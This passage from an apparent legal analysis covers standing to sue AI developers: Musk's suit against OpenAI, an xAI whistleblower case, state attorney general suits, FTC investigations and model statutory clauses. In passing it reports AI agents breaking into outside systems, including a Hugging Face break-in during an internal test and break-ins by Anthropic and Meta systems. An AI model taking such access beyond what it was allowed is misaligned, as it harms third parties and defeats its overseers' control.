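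### Donors and founders

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. Musk, a co-founder, gave it about $38 million, then sued in August 2024 over its shift towards a for-profit business. State attorneys general normally enforce a charity's obligations. A member of the public cannot sue to enforce them merely because the charity promised to benefit humanity, so Musk needed a special interest.

Musk argued that his gifts had created a charitable trust, which would have obliged OpenAI to use them for a particular purpose. Fortune (2025) explained that without a trust, he would have had no standing to challenge the restructuring. His standing therefore depended on a fact he also had to prove to win. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers called the existence of a trust "a toss-up" and refused to block the restructuring while the case continued, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI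 From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*.

OpenAI (2025) later asked for summary judgment, again disputing Musk's standing. It argued that a donor lacks a special interest in how a charity uses his gift, and that Musk had given up any interest by donating through intermediaries. The judge rejected both arguments in early 2026. Her ruling (FindLaw, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*) relied partly on a 1964 California Supreme Court decision that let people with a "sufficient special interest" supplement the attorney general's work. She also cited a later case in which a donor could sue over a professorship at the University of California, Los Angeles, because the university had not followed the terms of the gift.

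The lawsuit gave Musk access to internal records that OpenAI was unlikely to publish. In 2017, Greg Brockman, another founder, had written "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit" in his private notes. Former board members also testified about Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. A reporter who covered the trial told Bennett and Holmes of PBS that it had brought "a lot of transparency" to the company. A plaintiff with standing can therefore expose a developer's conduct even if he loses.

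Musk lost on 18 May 2026 because he had sued too late. He had three years to bring the trust claim and two to bring the unjust enrichment claim, so the cut-off dates were August 2021 and August 2022. The jury took less than two hours to find that any harm had occurred before those dates, and the judge adopted its advisory verdict (International Business Times, *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*, 2026). The jury never decided whether OpenAI had broken its promises. Musk said he would appeal.

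Time limits for suing often start when the plaintiff learned or should have learned of the problem, so secrecy can give an outsider more time. Secrecy did not help Musk, because Altman had sent him draft terms for the for-profit company in August 2018. The deadline can pass while someone who suspects hidden misconduct waits for complete proof, so it is safer to ask a lawyer about it before then.

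Musk's interest matched the public's poorly. He ran a competitor, xAI. He claimed that his gifts required OpenAI to remain a non-profit and be open source, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. An open-source requirement could force a developer to publish model weights that others want it to protect. Faegre Drinker's *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation, and Other AI Developments* (2026) lists his requests: a return to non-profit status, new leaders, and more than $130 billion for OpenAI's foundation. None of these would have required a safety test. A donor who wants control over hidden work should put it in the gift's written conditions, for example by requiring outside tests before any internal use.

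### Employees

Devin Kim, an early engineer at xAI, sued xAI and SpaceX in a California state court in June 2026. He says xAI fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present to its leaders on AI safety, according to CNA's *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns*. Losing a job is plainly an injury, and an employee can describe hidden work from experience. Kim alleges that his supervisor, Jimmy Ba, said he would rather release an unsafe model than one that performed badly. He also alleges that Ba tried to misrepresent figures to avoid an audit under European rules. No court has yet decided whether these allegations are true.

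Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?* reports that Kim wants damages and a declaration that the companies violated California's whistleblower laws. He could win everything he asks for without xAI having to run any tests. The public benefits mainly from the allegations in his complaint, which investors and regulators can investigate. If he settles, no judge or jury will decide whether the allegations are accurate.

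Kim must also connect his warnings to a suspected violation of law under California's general whistleblower statute, which may be why he alleges that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" unlawful acts. An employee who says only that a model is dangerous has a weaker claim under that statute. SB 53's broader protection took effect only after Kim lost his job.

### Which of the four situations each plaintiff can reach

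| Plaintiff | Poorly secured weights | Skipped test | Break-in | Abandoned framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacked company | After an attack that used the stolen weights | After the untested model attacks it | Yes | Only if the departure led to an attack |
| Investor suing for fraud | If false claims about security caused a loss | If false claims about testing caused a loss | If the developer misled investors about it | If investors relied on the framework and lost money |
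| Shareholder suing directors | If they ignored warnings and the company lost money | If they ignored the missing test and the company lost money | If they ignored earlier warnings and the company lost money | If they knowingly let the company break SB 53 and it lost money |
| Donor | If a condition of the gift covers security | If a condition covers testing | If a condition covers containment | If a condition requires the framework |
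| Employee | If punished for a protected report | If punished for a protected report | If punished for a protected report | If punished for a protected report |

Only donors and employees could sue before the hidden work caused a loss to the company, its investors or an outsider, and few donors attach conditions to their gifts that would let them do so. Shareholders could inspect the company's records before a loss, but would usually have to wait for one before seeking damages from the directors.

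Shareholders have the most direct influence over a developer, but their interests can conflict with the public's. Suppose that skipping a test saves a developer $50 million but creates a 1% chance of an accident that costs $10 billion, of which the developer would have to pay $1 billion. The developer's expected cost is $10 million, so its shareholders gain $40 million on average. The total expected cost is $100 million, twice what the developer saved. Shareholders who understood the risk could still want the company to skip the test, unless the law made it pay for more of the harm.

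## Suits and investigations by attorneys general and regulators

California's attorney general can sue an AI developer without having lost money or suffered a special injury, and officials in other states have similar powers. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed in October. Several of these officials want judges to restrict how OpenAI develops and sells its models.

### Why a state needs no injury in its own courts

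Legislatures usually name an official to enforce a consumer protection law. When that official sues in the state's own courts, Article III does not apply, and the judge asks only whether the law authorises the suit. In its *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI, the Florida Attorney General's Office addresses its authority to sue in one paragraph, stating that it may enforce Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act in the public interest, that it has investigated, and that it has decided the suit serves that interest.

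The state must still prove that the company broke the law, but the violation need not have cost anyone money. Under the Florida act, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to her detriment. If a developer falsely told customers that it tested every model for hacking ability, the attorney general could sue without finding a customer who had relied on the statement. The attorney general would therefore have a much stronger case over the abandoned framework than a member of the public would.

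### States in federal court

A state that sues in federal court must satisfy Article III. It can do so by enforcing its own laws or by showing a loss of its own, such as the cost of repairing hacked state computers. It can also sue on behalf of its residents, in what is called a *parens patriae* suit. In *Alfred L. Snapp & Son v. Puerto Rico* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court let Puerto Rico sue Virginia apple growers for discriminating against Puerto Rican workers. Puerto Rico had to show an interest in the well-being of its people generally, beyond the interests of the particular workers.

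The Supreme Court was even more generous on standing in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), in which Massachusetts and other states challenged the Environmental Protection Agency's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The Court held, five to four, that Massachusetts had standing because rising seas were covering land it owned. The majority said that states deserve "special solicitude", and it accepted that regulating American cars would only slightly reduce the danger. It also wrote that "the risk of catastrophic harm, though remote, is nevertheless real". A state suing over AI would certainly quote that sentence, but Massachusetts had already lost some of its coast.

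The Court has since become less receptive to suits by states. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), Texas and Louisiana challenged federal guidelines on which immigrants to arrest, saying that the policy would raise their spending on prisons and public services. The Court held that the states lacked standing. Justice Gorsuch, in a separate opinion, noted that the majority had not relied on special solicitude and suggested that lower courts not rely on it either. In *Haaland v. Brackeen* (2023), the Court repeated that a state cannot sue the federal government on behalf of its residents.

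An ordinary financial loss still gives a state standing to sue the federal government. In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), Missouri could challenge the cancellation of student loans because a state-created loan company would lose about $44 million a year in fees. But a state that sued a federal agency for failing to regulate AI developers would have trouble showing such a loss before an incident. It would do better to sue the developer, because the limit in *Brackeen* protects only the federal government.

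### A federal government without standing

The United States has standing to enforce its own statutes because violations injure it as a lawmaker, but it has no general right to sue over conduct it expects to be harmful. After learning that Hawaii planned to sue fossil fuel companies, it asked a federal court on 30 April 2025 to forbid the suit, one day before Hawaii filed it.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order Granting Defendants’ Motion for Judgment on the Pleadings* (2026) dismissed the federal case on 15 April 2026. Judge Gillmor, who had also dismissed the particle collider case, found that the feared injury depended on four predictions:

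- what claims Hawaii would bring, and against whom;
- that Hawaii would win;
- that the companies would react in a particular way;
- that their reaction would damage federal interests, such as commerce or energy policy.

The government had not named any company that would give up an oil lease or any foreign country that would change its policy. It had also wrongly predicted the first step, expecting Hawaii to try to regulate emissions when Hawaii's claims concerned deceptive marketing. Gillmor added that a plaintiff must have standing on the day it files, so later events could not establish it. She noted that the Ninth Circuit does not apply the plausibility test from *Twombly* and *Iqbal* to standing, although its judges still disregard bare conclusions.

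A plaintiff who sues to stop an AI training run before it begins faces the same problem, because she must predict what the developer will do, what the model will be able to do, and whom it will hurt. The ruling may nevertheless help state officials who sue AI developers. Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* reports that President Trump's executive order of December 2025 calls for a "minimally burdensome national standard" for AI. State lawsuits work against that policy, but if other courts follow Gillmor, the federal government could not stop one merely by predicting that it would harm federal policy. Gillmor treated a suit against a law passed by a legislature as a different case, so her reasoning gives less protection to statutes such as SB 53.

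### Florida v. OpenAI

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced an investigation of OpenAI on 9 April 2026, as Fabbro (2026) reported in *Florida AG Says Launched An Investigation Into OpenAI, ChatGPT*. He opened a criminal investigation twelve days later, after prosecutors read conversations between ChatGPT and the man accused of shooting people at Florida State University in 2025, according to *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026). On 1 June he filed a civil suit against five OpenAI companies and Sam Altman.

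The complaint makes ten claims, all under Florida law. Four concern unfair or deceptive practices, and the others include negligence, defective design, fraud and public nuisance. Most of the alleged harm is to people who used ChatGPT, especially children. Some allegations concern hidden development work, including that OpenAI rushed the safety review of its GPT-4o model and falsely claimed to test its products adequately. The state relied heavily on former employees and press reports for these allegations. It pleaded everything "upon information and belief" except OpenAI's public statements, so even after its investigation it still had the evidence problem that private plaintiffs face.

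OpenAI moved Florida's suit against it to federal court, where it was assigned to Judge Aileen Cannon, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). One of Florida's claims used a standard from a federal children's privacy law. Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reports that this did not give the federal court jurisdiction, so the case returned to state court in Highlands County in September.

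On 28 September Uthmeier asked the Highlands County circuit court for a temporary injunction, an order that would apply while the case continues. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) lists the six requests in his motion. Five are about ChatGPT, such as keeping it from minors in Florida and ending claims that it is safe. The sixth, which the June complaint had not expressly made, would bar OpenAI from developing any AI model without "independent third-party guardrails and approval".

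*Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the motion cites as evidence the Hugging Face break-in, an attack on RubyGems, attempted hacks of US government websites and an agent's access to an Australian health statistics portal. The motion also quotes Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher who accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Florida argues that OpenAI itself wants the order, since Altman and other executives had called for countries to cooperate on safety, and says the companies "have asked the government to tie them to the mast".

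That last argument is weak, because an executive who favours rules for every developer has not agreed to a court order against his own company alone. OpenAI made this distinction in its reply, telling reporters that it would work with states on policies that "apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company". It also pointed out that it had already paused training of its most capable models and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Florida can answer that OpenAI could end a voluntary pause at any time.

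### Whether a Florida judge can stop work in California

The request about minors applies only in Florida, but the request about development, as WLRN lists it, has no geographical limit. A judge with jurisdiction over a company can order it to act outside the state, but only to remedy a violation of Florida law.

The wording of the Florida act makes that difficult. It covers unfair practices in "trade or commerce", which it defines as advertising, soliciting, providing, offering or distributing something. A company that trains a model it has not offered to anyone arguably does none of these. Florida could reply that OpenAI trains models in order to provide ChatGPT to Floridians, but that argument would not cover a research model the company never means to release, like the one behind much of the July attack. A public nuisance claim does not require trade, but Florida would still have to show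 a danger to its own public.

The US Constitution also limits a state's power to regulate business elsewhere. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California law that banned the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the farms were in other states. By analogy, Florida would face less constitutional risk if it sought an order barring OpenAI from offering a new model in the state without independent approval. Such an order might change how OpenAI develops its commercial models, because Florida is a large market, but it would not affect a model that OpenAI used only internally.

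To get a temporary injunction in Florida, a plaintiff normally has to show four things:

- a substantial likelihood of winning the case;
- a likelihood of irreparable harm without the order;
- no adequate alternative, such as damages;
- that the order would serve the public interest.

The state has an advantage on the second and third. Florida appeals courts, in cases such as *Ware v. Polk County* (2005), have presumed irreparable harm when a government seeks an injunction to enforce its regulatory powers. On the first, Uthmeier may be able to show that OpenAI misled consumers about ChatGPT, but that would support an order about advertising. He still needs to connect a violation to the development of new models. The Hugging Face break-in, his best evidence of danger, happened after he filed the complaint, so he may have to amend the complaint.

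His product claims face another objection. In private suits over the university shooting, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is not legally a product, as Field (2026) reports in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. That argument would not defeat the claims about deception.

No report of a ruling on the motion had been found by early December 2026. The motion is the latest entry in Digital Policy Alert's case tracker, *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026).

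### The eight suits of October

On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. They mainly accuse it of endangering children and misleading consumers about ChatGPT. They also cite cybersecurity incidents as evidence of poor risk management, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026).

Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some of the states also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can demonstrate that they are aligned with human values. This demand has the same weakness as Florida's, since it concerns work the public cannot see, while the alleged injuries came from a chatbot on public sale. A judge would also have to decide what counts as demonstrating alignment, and because researchers have no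 agreed test for it, such an order could amount to a ban.

### Investigations that need no lawsuit

An official who only wants information may not need to sue. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can demand documents and sworn answers from a company it suspects of breaking the law. Under section 6(b) of its founding statute, it can also order companies to report on their practices even if it doesn't suspect a violation. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the U.S. Supreme Court compared the agency to a grand jury, which "does not depend on a case or controversy for power to get evidence". The FTC could therefore ask a developer whether it ran a particular test, even if a private plaintiff only suspects that it didn't.

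In September 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. The FTC can act against an unfair practice that is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, even if the injury has not happened yet. It has used this power against companies with careless data security, and those cases are the closest precedent for acting against a developer that secures its model weights poorly.

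The FTC's enforcement power is limited. After a file of patient records leaked from LabMD, a medical laboratory, the FTC ordered the company to adopt a reasonable data security programme. A federal appeals court threw out the order in *LabMD v. FTC* (2018) because it was not specific about what the company had to do. An AI developer could raise the same objection to an order to guard model weights "adequately". The FTC also generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of its broad ban on unfair practices, and it must keep most of what it collects confidential. A private plaintiff may therefore learn nothing from an investigation unless the agency sues or publishes a report.

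States have similar powers. Florida's consumer law lets the attorney general issue subpoenas before filing a case, and Uthmeier sued 53 days after announcing an investigation. Alabama has also opened an investigation, which could end in a lawsuit, a settlement or nothing. Outsiders cannot insist on seeing the evidence.

Attorneys general also supervise charities. OpenAI's original non-profit is a Delaware corporation based in California, so the company needed both states to accept its conversion into a more conventional business. In October 2025 their attorneys general agreed, on conditions, not to oppose the plan. Delaware's conditions include a safety committee at the non-profit with the power to halt the release of a model. On safety questions, the directors of the business must consider the company's mission and not its shareholders' profits. The attorneys general obtained these conditions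 without filing a lawsuit or proving that any model was dangerous. It is less clear whether the committee could stop a training run or an internal test like the one in July, and members of the public cannot enforce the conditions.

### Who enforces the AI safety laws

Only the attorney general can seek penalties under California's SB 53, and the maximum of $1 million per violation would hardly affect the largest developers. Most of the law's duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, for which $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. New York's attorney general will enforce the RAISE Act from January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature originally passed would have allowed penalties ten times as large. Illinois's SB 315 also relies on the attorney general, who will be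 able to use outside audits from 2028.

Older consumer laws may cost a developer more. Florida's allows penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and according to the complaint, ChatGPT has millions of users in the state. If a judge counted one violation for each of a million users, the maximum penalty would be $10 billion, although the actual award would probably be far smaller.

No public case seeking penalties under SB 53 had been found by early December 2026. A breach of SB 53 could still matter in California's November suit against OpenAI, because that suit includes a claim under the Unfair Competition Law.

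| Situation | What a public enforcer could allege | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Poorly secured weights | False claims about security, or an unfair practice | Learning of the weakness before a theft |
| The skipped test | Breach of SB 53, if the framework promised the test | There may be no record of a test that never happened |
| The break-in | A public nuisance, or a violation of computer crime law | Proving knowledge, and a connection to the state |
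| The abandoned framework | Breach of SB 53, or deception | The penalty may be too small to matter |

### Expertise, politics and inaction

Attorneys general have experience investigating fraud, but few of their lawyers know how to isolate an AI agent from the internet. Florida's request illustrates the problem because, as reported, it does not specify who would approve OpenAI's models or by what standard. Uthmeier's office has hired a private law firm, Keller Postman, but the firm adds trial lawyers rather than engineers. A state can pay technical experts and a judge can appoint a monitor, but someone must first decide what OpenAI has to do.

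Politics can also influence whom attorneys general sue. Seven of the eight who sued in October are Republicans, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), which notes that 42 attorneys general joined the litigation against Meta in 2023. Florida's governor had appointed Uthmeier, according to WLRN's *Florida GOP sues to block Democratic ad, but judge declines immediate ban* (2026), and he was running to keep the job when he sought the injunction. None of this makes the allegations false, and voters may reasonably want an official who takes on AI companies. But Anthropic and Meta have also reported break-ins by their own systems, and the Florida and October suits name only OpenAI. A developer that expects officials to sue its most famous competitor instead has less reason to spend money on safety.

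An official's failure to act is harder to challenge in court than a suit brought for the wrong reasons. In *Linda R.S. v. Richard D.* (1973), a mother wanted a prosecutor to charge her child's father for failing to pay support. The U.S. Supreme Court held that she lacked standing, because a private citizen has no legally recognised interest in whether the state prosecutes someone else. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Court held that courts generally cannot review a federal agency's decision not to enforce the law. State courts are also reluctant to tell an attorney general which cases to bring.

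If California's attorney general decided not to act when a developer violated its safety framework, a resident probably could not make him. She could complain to him or vote against him, but she might never learn of the violation, because the incident reports that developers send to the state are confidential.

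## Writing a law that gives people a right to sue

A legislature that does not want to depend on an attorney general can let private people enforce AI safety duties. Congress has limited power to do this, because *TransUnion* holds that breaking a statute is not in itself an injury. But federal courts have let people sue when their only complaint was that they had not received a document, and when the loss was the government's. State legislatures have more freedom. In either case, the drafter needs to create a right that courts will enforce before anyone gets hurt.

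### A right to information

The Department of Justice used to ask a committee of the American Bar Association, a national lawyers' organisation, what it thought of people the president might appoint as judges. A federal law requires committees that advise the government to open their meetings and records to the public. The Washington Legal Foundation, an advocacy group, asked for the committee's records. When the committee refused, the foundation sued the department, and Public Citizen joined the case.

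In *Public Citizen v. Department of Justice* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court held that advocacy groups refused a committee's records under the Federal Advisory Committee Act had a sufficient injury, even though any other citizen could have made the same complaint. The Act's exemptions might have kept many of the records secret, but the groups would probably have received some, which was enough for redressability. They still lost, because the Court decided that the Act did not cover the committee.

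The next case involved information held by a private organisation. Federal law requires a "political committee" to publish its spending and the names of donors who give more than $200 a year. A group of voters believed that AIPAC, a pro-Israel lobbying organisation, was such a committee, but the Federal Election Commission (FEC) disagreed and dismissed their complaint. In *Federal Election Com'n v. Akins* (1998), six U.S. Supreme Court justices held that the voters had standing to challenge the dismissal. They reasoned that the information would help the voters judge candidates, and that a concrete harm can count as an injury even if many people share it. The FEC notes in its summary of the case that the lack of this information was the kind of injury the law was meant to address.

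The voters in *Akins* had standing because they could point to a law that Congress had passed to inform people like them. In *United States v. Richardson* (1974), a taxpayer relied on the Constitution itself to demand a public account of the CIA's spending, and the Supreme Court held that he lacked standing.

Justice Scalia, dissenting in *Akins*, accepted that a person can sue an agency that refuses to hand over a record it must disclose. But the voters wanted the agency to make somebody else publish information, which he regarded as asking the agency to enforce the law.

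### Whether the missing information must have consequences

In *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016), the Supreme Court described *Public Citizen* and *Akins* as cases where the plaintiffs did not have to show any further harm. *TransUnion* made this less certain. Some plaintiffs there complained that the company had sent them required information in the wrong format, but the Court found no "downstream consequences" and no injury. It distinguished the two older cases because they concerned laws that open information to the whole public.

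Appeals courts then disagreed over whether Deborah Laufer, a disabled woman, had standing to sue hotels she had no plans to stay at. She had sued hundreds of them because their booking pages lacked required details about accessibility. The First Circuit held that she had standing, while the Fifth and Tenth held that she did not. The Supreme Court took up the question in *Acheson Hotels v. Laufer* (2023) but dismissed the case without ruling on standing because she had dropped her claims. Bradley and Young argue that some courts have read *TransUnion* too broadly.

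The closest precedents for a missing safety report come from the D.C. Circuit. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, sued in 2017 over a presidential commission that was collecting voters' records without first publishing a privacy assessment. The court asked whether a statute entitled EPIC to the information, and whether its absence caused the type of harm that Congress wanted to prevent. EPIC failed on the second question. Congress had required the assessments to protect the people whose data the government collects, and EPIC was not one of them. The court ruled against EPIC again in a 2019 case about the census. A law that requires AI safety reports should therefore state whom the reports are meant to inform and why.

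### A model clause for safety-test reports

A short clause might read:

1. Every three months, a large developer shall publish a list of the frontier models it has begun to use in its own work. For each model, it shall give the date and result of every test for dangerous capabilities that its safety framework requires. If it did not run a test, it shall say so and give its reason.
2. The purpose of this duty is to let people who operate computer systems judge the danger from these models and protect their systems.
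3. A person who operates a computer system may ask the developer in writing for missing information. If the developer does not publish it within 30 days, that person may ask a court to order publication. The court may award legal costs but not damages.
4. The developer may withhold details that would help someone steal or misuse a model. The judge may read them in private.

The fixed publication schedule matters because people can't ask about a model they have never heard of. If a developer publishes nothing on the due date, the public can see that it missed the deadline.

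Suppose a developer starts using a new model internally in February without running its usual hacking test. Its April list names the model but leaves out the test. A hospital asks for the result, waits 30 days and sues. If the hospital wins, the developer must either publish a result or admit that there isn't one, which SB 53 may not require. The admission would give an attorney general evidence that the developer had departed from its framework, though the clause does not force anyone to run the test.

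In federal court, the developer would first argue that the missing result had no consequences for the hospital. The hospital would need evidence of a decision that depends on the result. For example, its head of security could swear that she would close some remote access to patient records if the model had passed a hard hacking test. An advocacy group with no systems to protect would be in much the same position as EPIC.

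The developer's second argument would be that *Public Citizen* and *Akins* were suits against the government, whereas *TransUnion* was a suit against a company. In *TransUnion*, the Court compared the plaintiffs' harm with harms that courts have traditionally recognised, and few traditional claims resemble a private company's failure to publish a report. A drafter can reduce the risk of losing on this argument by making developers file the reports with an agency and letting the public request them. Under the federal Freedom of Information Act, a requester can sue for a record without explaining why she wants it. But the agency cannot hand over a report it never received, so the law would still need a way to make developers file.

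One objection to clause 4 is that the hospital would win only a fully redacted page. *Public Citizen* mostly answers this, since the hospital would probably still get the date of the test and a general result. The words "give its reason" in clause 1 are more vulnerable to challenge, because xAI is already arguing that California cannot force it to speak, and a reason is closer to an opinion than a date is. A cautious drafter would leave those words out.

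### A right to a procedure

A law could instead require a developer to assess the dangers before it starts training. A footnote in *Lujan* makes it easier for people to sue when they have been denied a procedure like this. It gives the example of an agency that licenses a dam without the environmental study that the law requires. Someone who lives next to the site can sue, though not someone at the other end of the country. The neighbor does not have to show that the study would change the agency's decision, and she can sue even if the dam will not be finished for many years.

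The footnote relaxes the redressability and imminence requirements, which are both hard to meet for a plaintiff complaining of a skipped test. The plaintiff still needs a concrete interest that the procedure protects. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Summers* that losing a procedural right is not enough without such an interest.

It is hard to identify who is close enough to a training run to be harmed by it. Justice Kennedy's separate opinion in *Lujan* suggests a way to draft around this problem. He wrote that Congress can define new injuries and chains of causation if it identifies the injury and connects it to the people who may sue. A law could require the assessment to list every outside service that agents will be able to reach during training, and let the operators of those services sue if the developer skips the assessment. Hugging Face would have been an obvious service to list before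 the July break-in. Someone who fears that the finished model will help terrorists in five years would still be too far removed from the training run to sue.

*A relationship and not a thing* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2022) makes the fullest case for using assessments to get affected people into court. It argues that a developer that answers only to a regulator will gradually persuade the regulator to adopt its own view of what matters, so the public needs some power over the regulator, which lawsuits can provide. The paper's model is the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA). Under that law, opponents of a project sue the agency that accepted the environmental study, because standing to sue the company directly is much harder to show. Opponents can argue that the study ignored or badly measured an effect on them, or that the agency should have chosen a less harmful alternative.

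These suits can also change what future studies cover. Metcalf and colleagues describe how communities that already had more than their share of pollution complained that the studies overlooked them. The communities' lawsuits contributed to a presidential order that made agencies consider the problem.

Metcalf and colleagues also argue that companies have a reason not to look for dangers, because they can be liable for failing to act on the ones they know about. A duty to assess makes ignorance a weaker excuse and produces a document that outsiders can challenge. They give the example of Black video makers who accused YouTube of racial bias in how it restricted their videos. The plaintiffs cited a Google researcher's complaints about biased filtering tools, but the judge had no way of knowing whether YouTube used the same ones. Metcalf and colleagues want the public to have a right to review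 a system's purpose, limits and training features, along with evidence of how it performs in practice.

This approach works best for software that makes decisions about people, such as who gets a job interview, because each rejected applicant has a personal stake. It works less well for hidden development work, where the assessment might describe the danger well without identifying anyone it threatens. Private AI training also needs no federal permit, so there is no agency decision to challenge unless a legislature requires one.

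A plaintiff who has standing can still lose. NEPA requires an agency to study the harm a project would do but lets it approve the project anyway. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court told judges to defer heavily to agencies on what a study has to cover. An AI law modelled on NEPA might therefore produce thin assessments that courts accept.

### Suing on the government's behalf

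A qui tam suit relies on an injury to the government, so the plaintiff need not have been injured. In *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. United States ex rel. Stevens* (2000), a former lawyer for Vermont's environmental agency accused it of overstating its staff's hours to get more federal money. The Supreme Court held that the hope of a reward alone did not give him standing. He had standing because the government had suffered a loss and Congress could assign him part of the government's claim. The Court also relied on the long history of such suits in England and early America. He still lost, because the law did not allow these suits against states.

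The main qui tam law is the False Claims Act, which punishes people who knowingly submit false claims for government money. A private plaintiff, called a relator, files her complaint in secret and serves it only on the government, which has at least 60 days to decide whether to take over the case. If it declines, she can pursue the case alone. A losing defendant pays three times the government's loss plus penalties. The relator can receive up to 30% of the recovery, according to National Law Review's *The Battle Continues* (2026).

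An employee could sue under the existing act if her company sold a model to a federal agency and falsely certified that it had run the safety tests in the contract. If the agency lost $50 million as a result, the company would owe $150 million, and she could receive up to $45 million. But the act doesn't cover a model that the government never paid for.

A new law could offer relators, who sue on the government's behalf, a share of the penalties for breaking AI safety rules, even if the government had lost no money. *Stauffer v. Brooks Brothers* (2010) gives some support for standing in such a case. A patent lawyer sued a clothing company for selling bow ties marked with patents that had expired in the 1950s, under a law that gave half the penalty to anyone who sued. The Federal Circuit let him proceed, reasoning that breaking the law injured the United States and that Congress had assigned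 him the claim.

The size of the penalty would determine whether anyone used the law. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million, so a 30% share would be at most $300,000. An engineer at a leading developer might earn more than that in a year, and she would risk her career by suing.

The government also keeps control of a False Claims Act case. In 2020, Brook Jackson worked for about two weeks at Ventavia, which ran three of the trial sites for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine. She reported violations of the trial's rules to her supervisors and then to the Food and Drug Administration, and Ventavia fired her the same day. Her suit alleged that the vaccine's authorisation rested on manipulated data. The government first declined to take part, but later intervened to have the case dismissed. It said the case lacked merit, conflicted with public health policy and would burden federal agencies with discovery.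 Judge Willett (2026) upheld the dismissal for the Fifth Circuit on 13 November in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group*.

The case is an uncomfortable precedent for AI whistleblowers because it also concerned the honesty of safety tests on a product the government wanted. An administration eager for its agencies to use AI could end a relator's suit over a skipped test in the same way.

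### The constitutional challenge to qui tam suits

*Stevens* settled relators' standing under Article III of the Constitution but not whether they take power that Article II gives to the president. Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor, accused her employer and related companies of defrauding Medicare, the federal health programme for older people. The defendants argued that she was acting as a federal officer without a proper appointment. In September 2024 Kathryn Kimball Mizelle, a federal trial judge in Florida, agreed and dismissed the case, *Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates*.

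The Eleventh Circuit reversed that ruling on 1 September 2026. Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA's Qui Tam Provisions* (2026) explains that a relator does not hold a continuing office because her role is personal to her and ends with the case, and she receives at most one payment. Every other appeals court to consider the issue has reached the same result (Chenery, *What The 11th Circ.'s Qui Tam Ruling Left Unanswered*, 2026).

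Mizelle must now decide two arguments she had not reached: that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, and that it makes the president responsible for seeing the laws carried out. She has already written that Zafirov exercised "core executive power", and the Eleventh Circuit did not decide whether that was right. In 2023 Justice Thomas wrote that there were substantial arguments against qui tam suits, and Justices Kavanaugh and Barrett said the Court should consider the question in a suitable case. Two Fifth Circuit judges have since expressed similar doubts, but the Sixth Circuit declined to reopen the issue in January 2026.

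The Third Circuit has a case in which a jury verdict led to a $1.64 billion award against the drug company Janssen. Mondaq's *The Third Circuit Joins The FCA Constitutionality Debate* reports that two of the judges asked whether qui tam suits might be unconstitutional only when the government has not joined. Such a ruling would stop relators from pursuing suits the government has not joined, which would defeat the purpose of a law meant to work when officials do nothing. The case has since gone to mediation, so the court may never rule.

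A state could write a qui tam law for AI and enforce it in its own courts, where Article II does not apply. The relator would sue on the state's behalf, and the state's constitution would determine how much control the attorney general must keep over the suit.

### State-court suits open to anyone

If its constitution permits, a state can also let people sue who have not been injured and have not been assigned a claim. California has done this since 1986 under Proposition 65, which requires businesses to warn people about chemicals that cause cancer or birth defects. Anyone acting in the public interest can sue a business that gives no warning. She must first notify the attorney general and local prosecutors and wait 60 days, during which any of them can take over the case. In most cases she must also certify that she has consulted an expert. The court can impose penalties of up to $2,500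 a day for each violation, and she receives a quarter of the penalties.

Texas used a much harsher version in its 2021 abortion law, SB 8. Almost anyone could sue a doctor who performed an abortion after about six weeks of pregnancy, or a person who helped, for at least $10,000. State officials could not enforce this part of the law, which made it hard to challenge in advance because clinics had no obvious official to sue. The Supreme Court let their challenge continue only against licensing officials.

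Critics of SB 8 objected that a state should not be able to shield a law from review by handing enforcement to strangers. They also objected to paying people for harm they had not suffered. A Texas judge accepted a version of the second objection in 2022. After Alan Braid, a doctor, announced that he had performed a forbidden abortion, a man from Chicago with no connection to the patient sued him. The judge dismissed the case because the man had no injury. An AI law that lets anyone sue could fail in Texas for the same reason.

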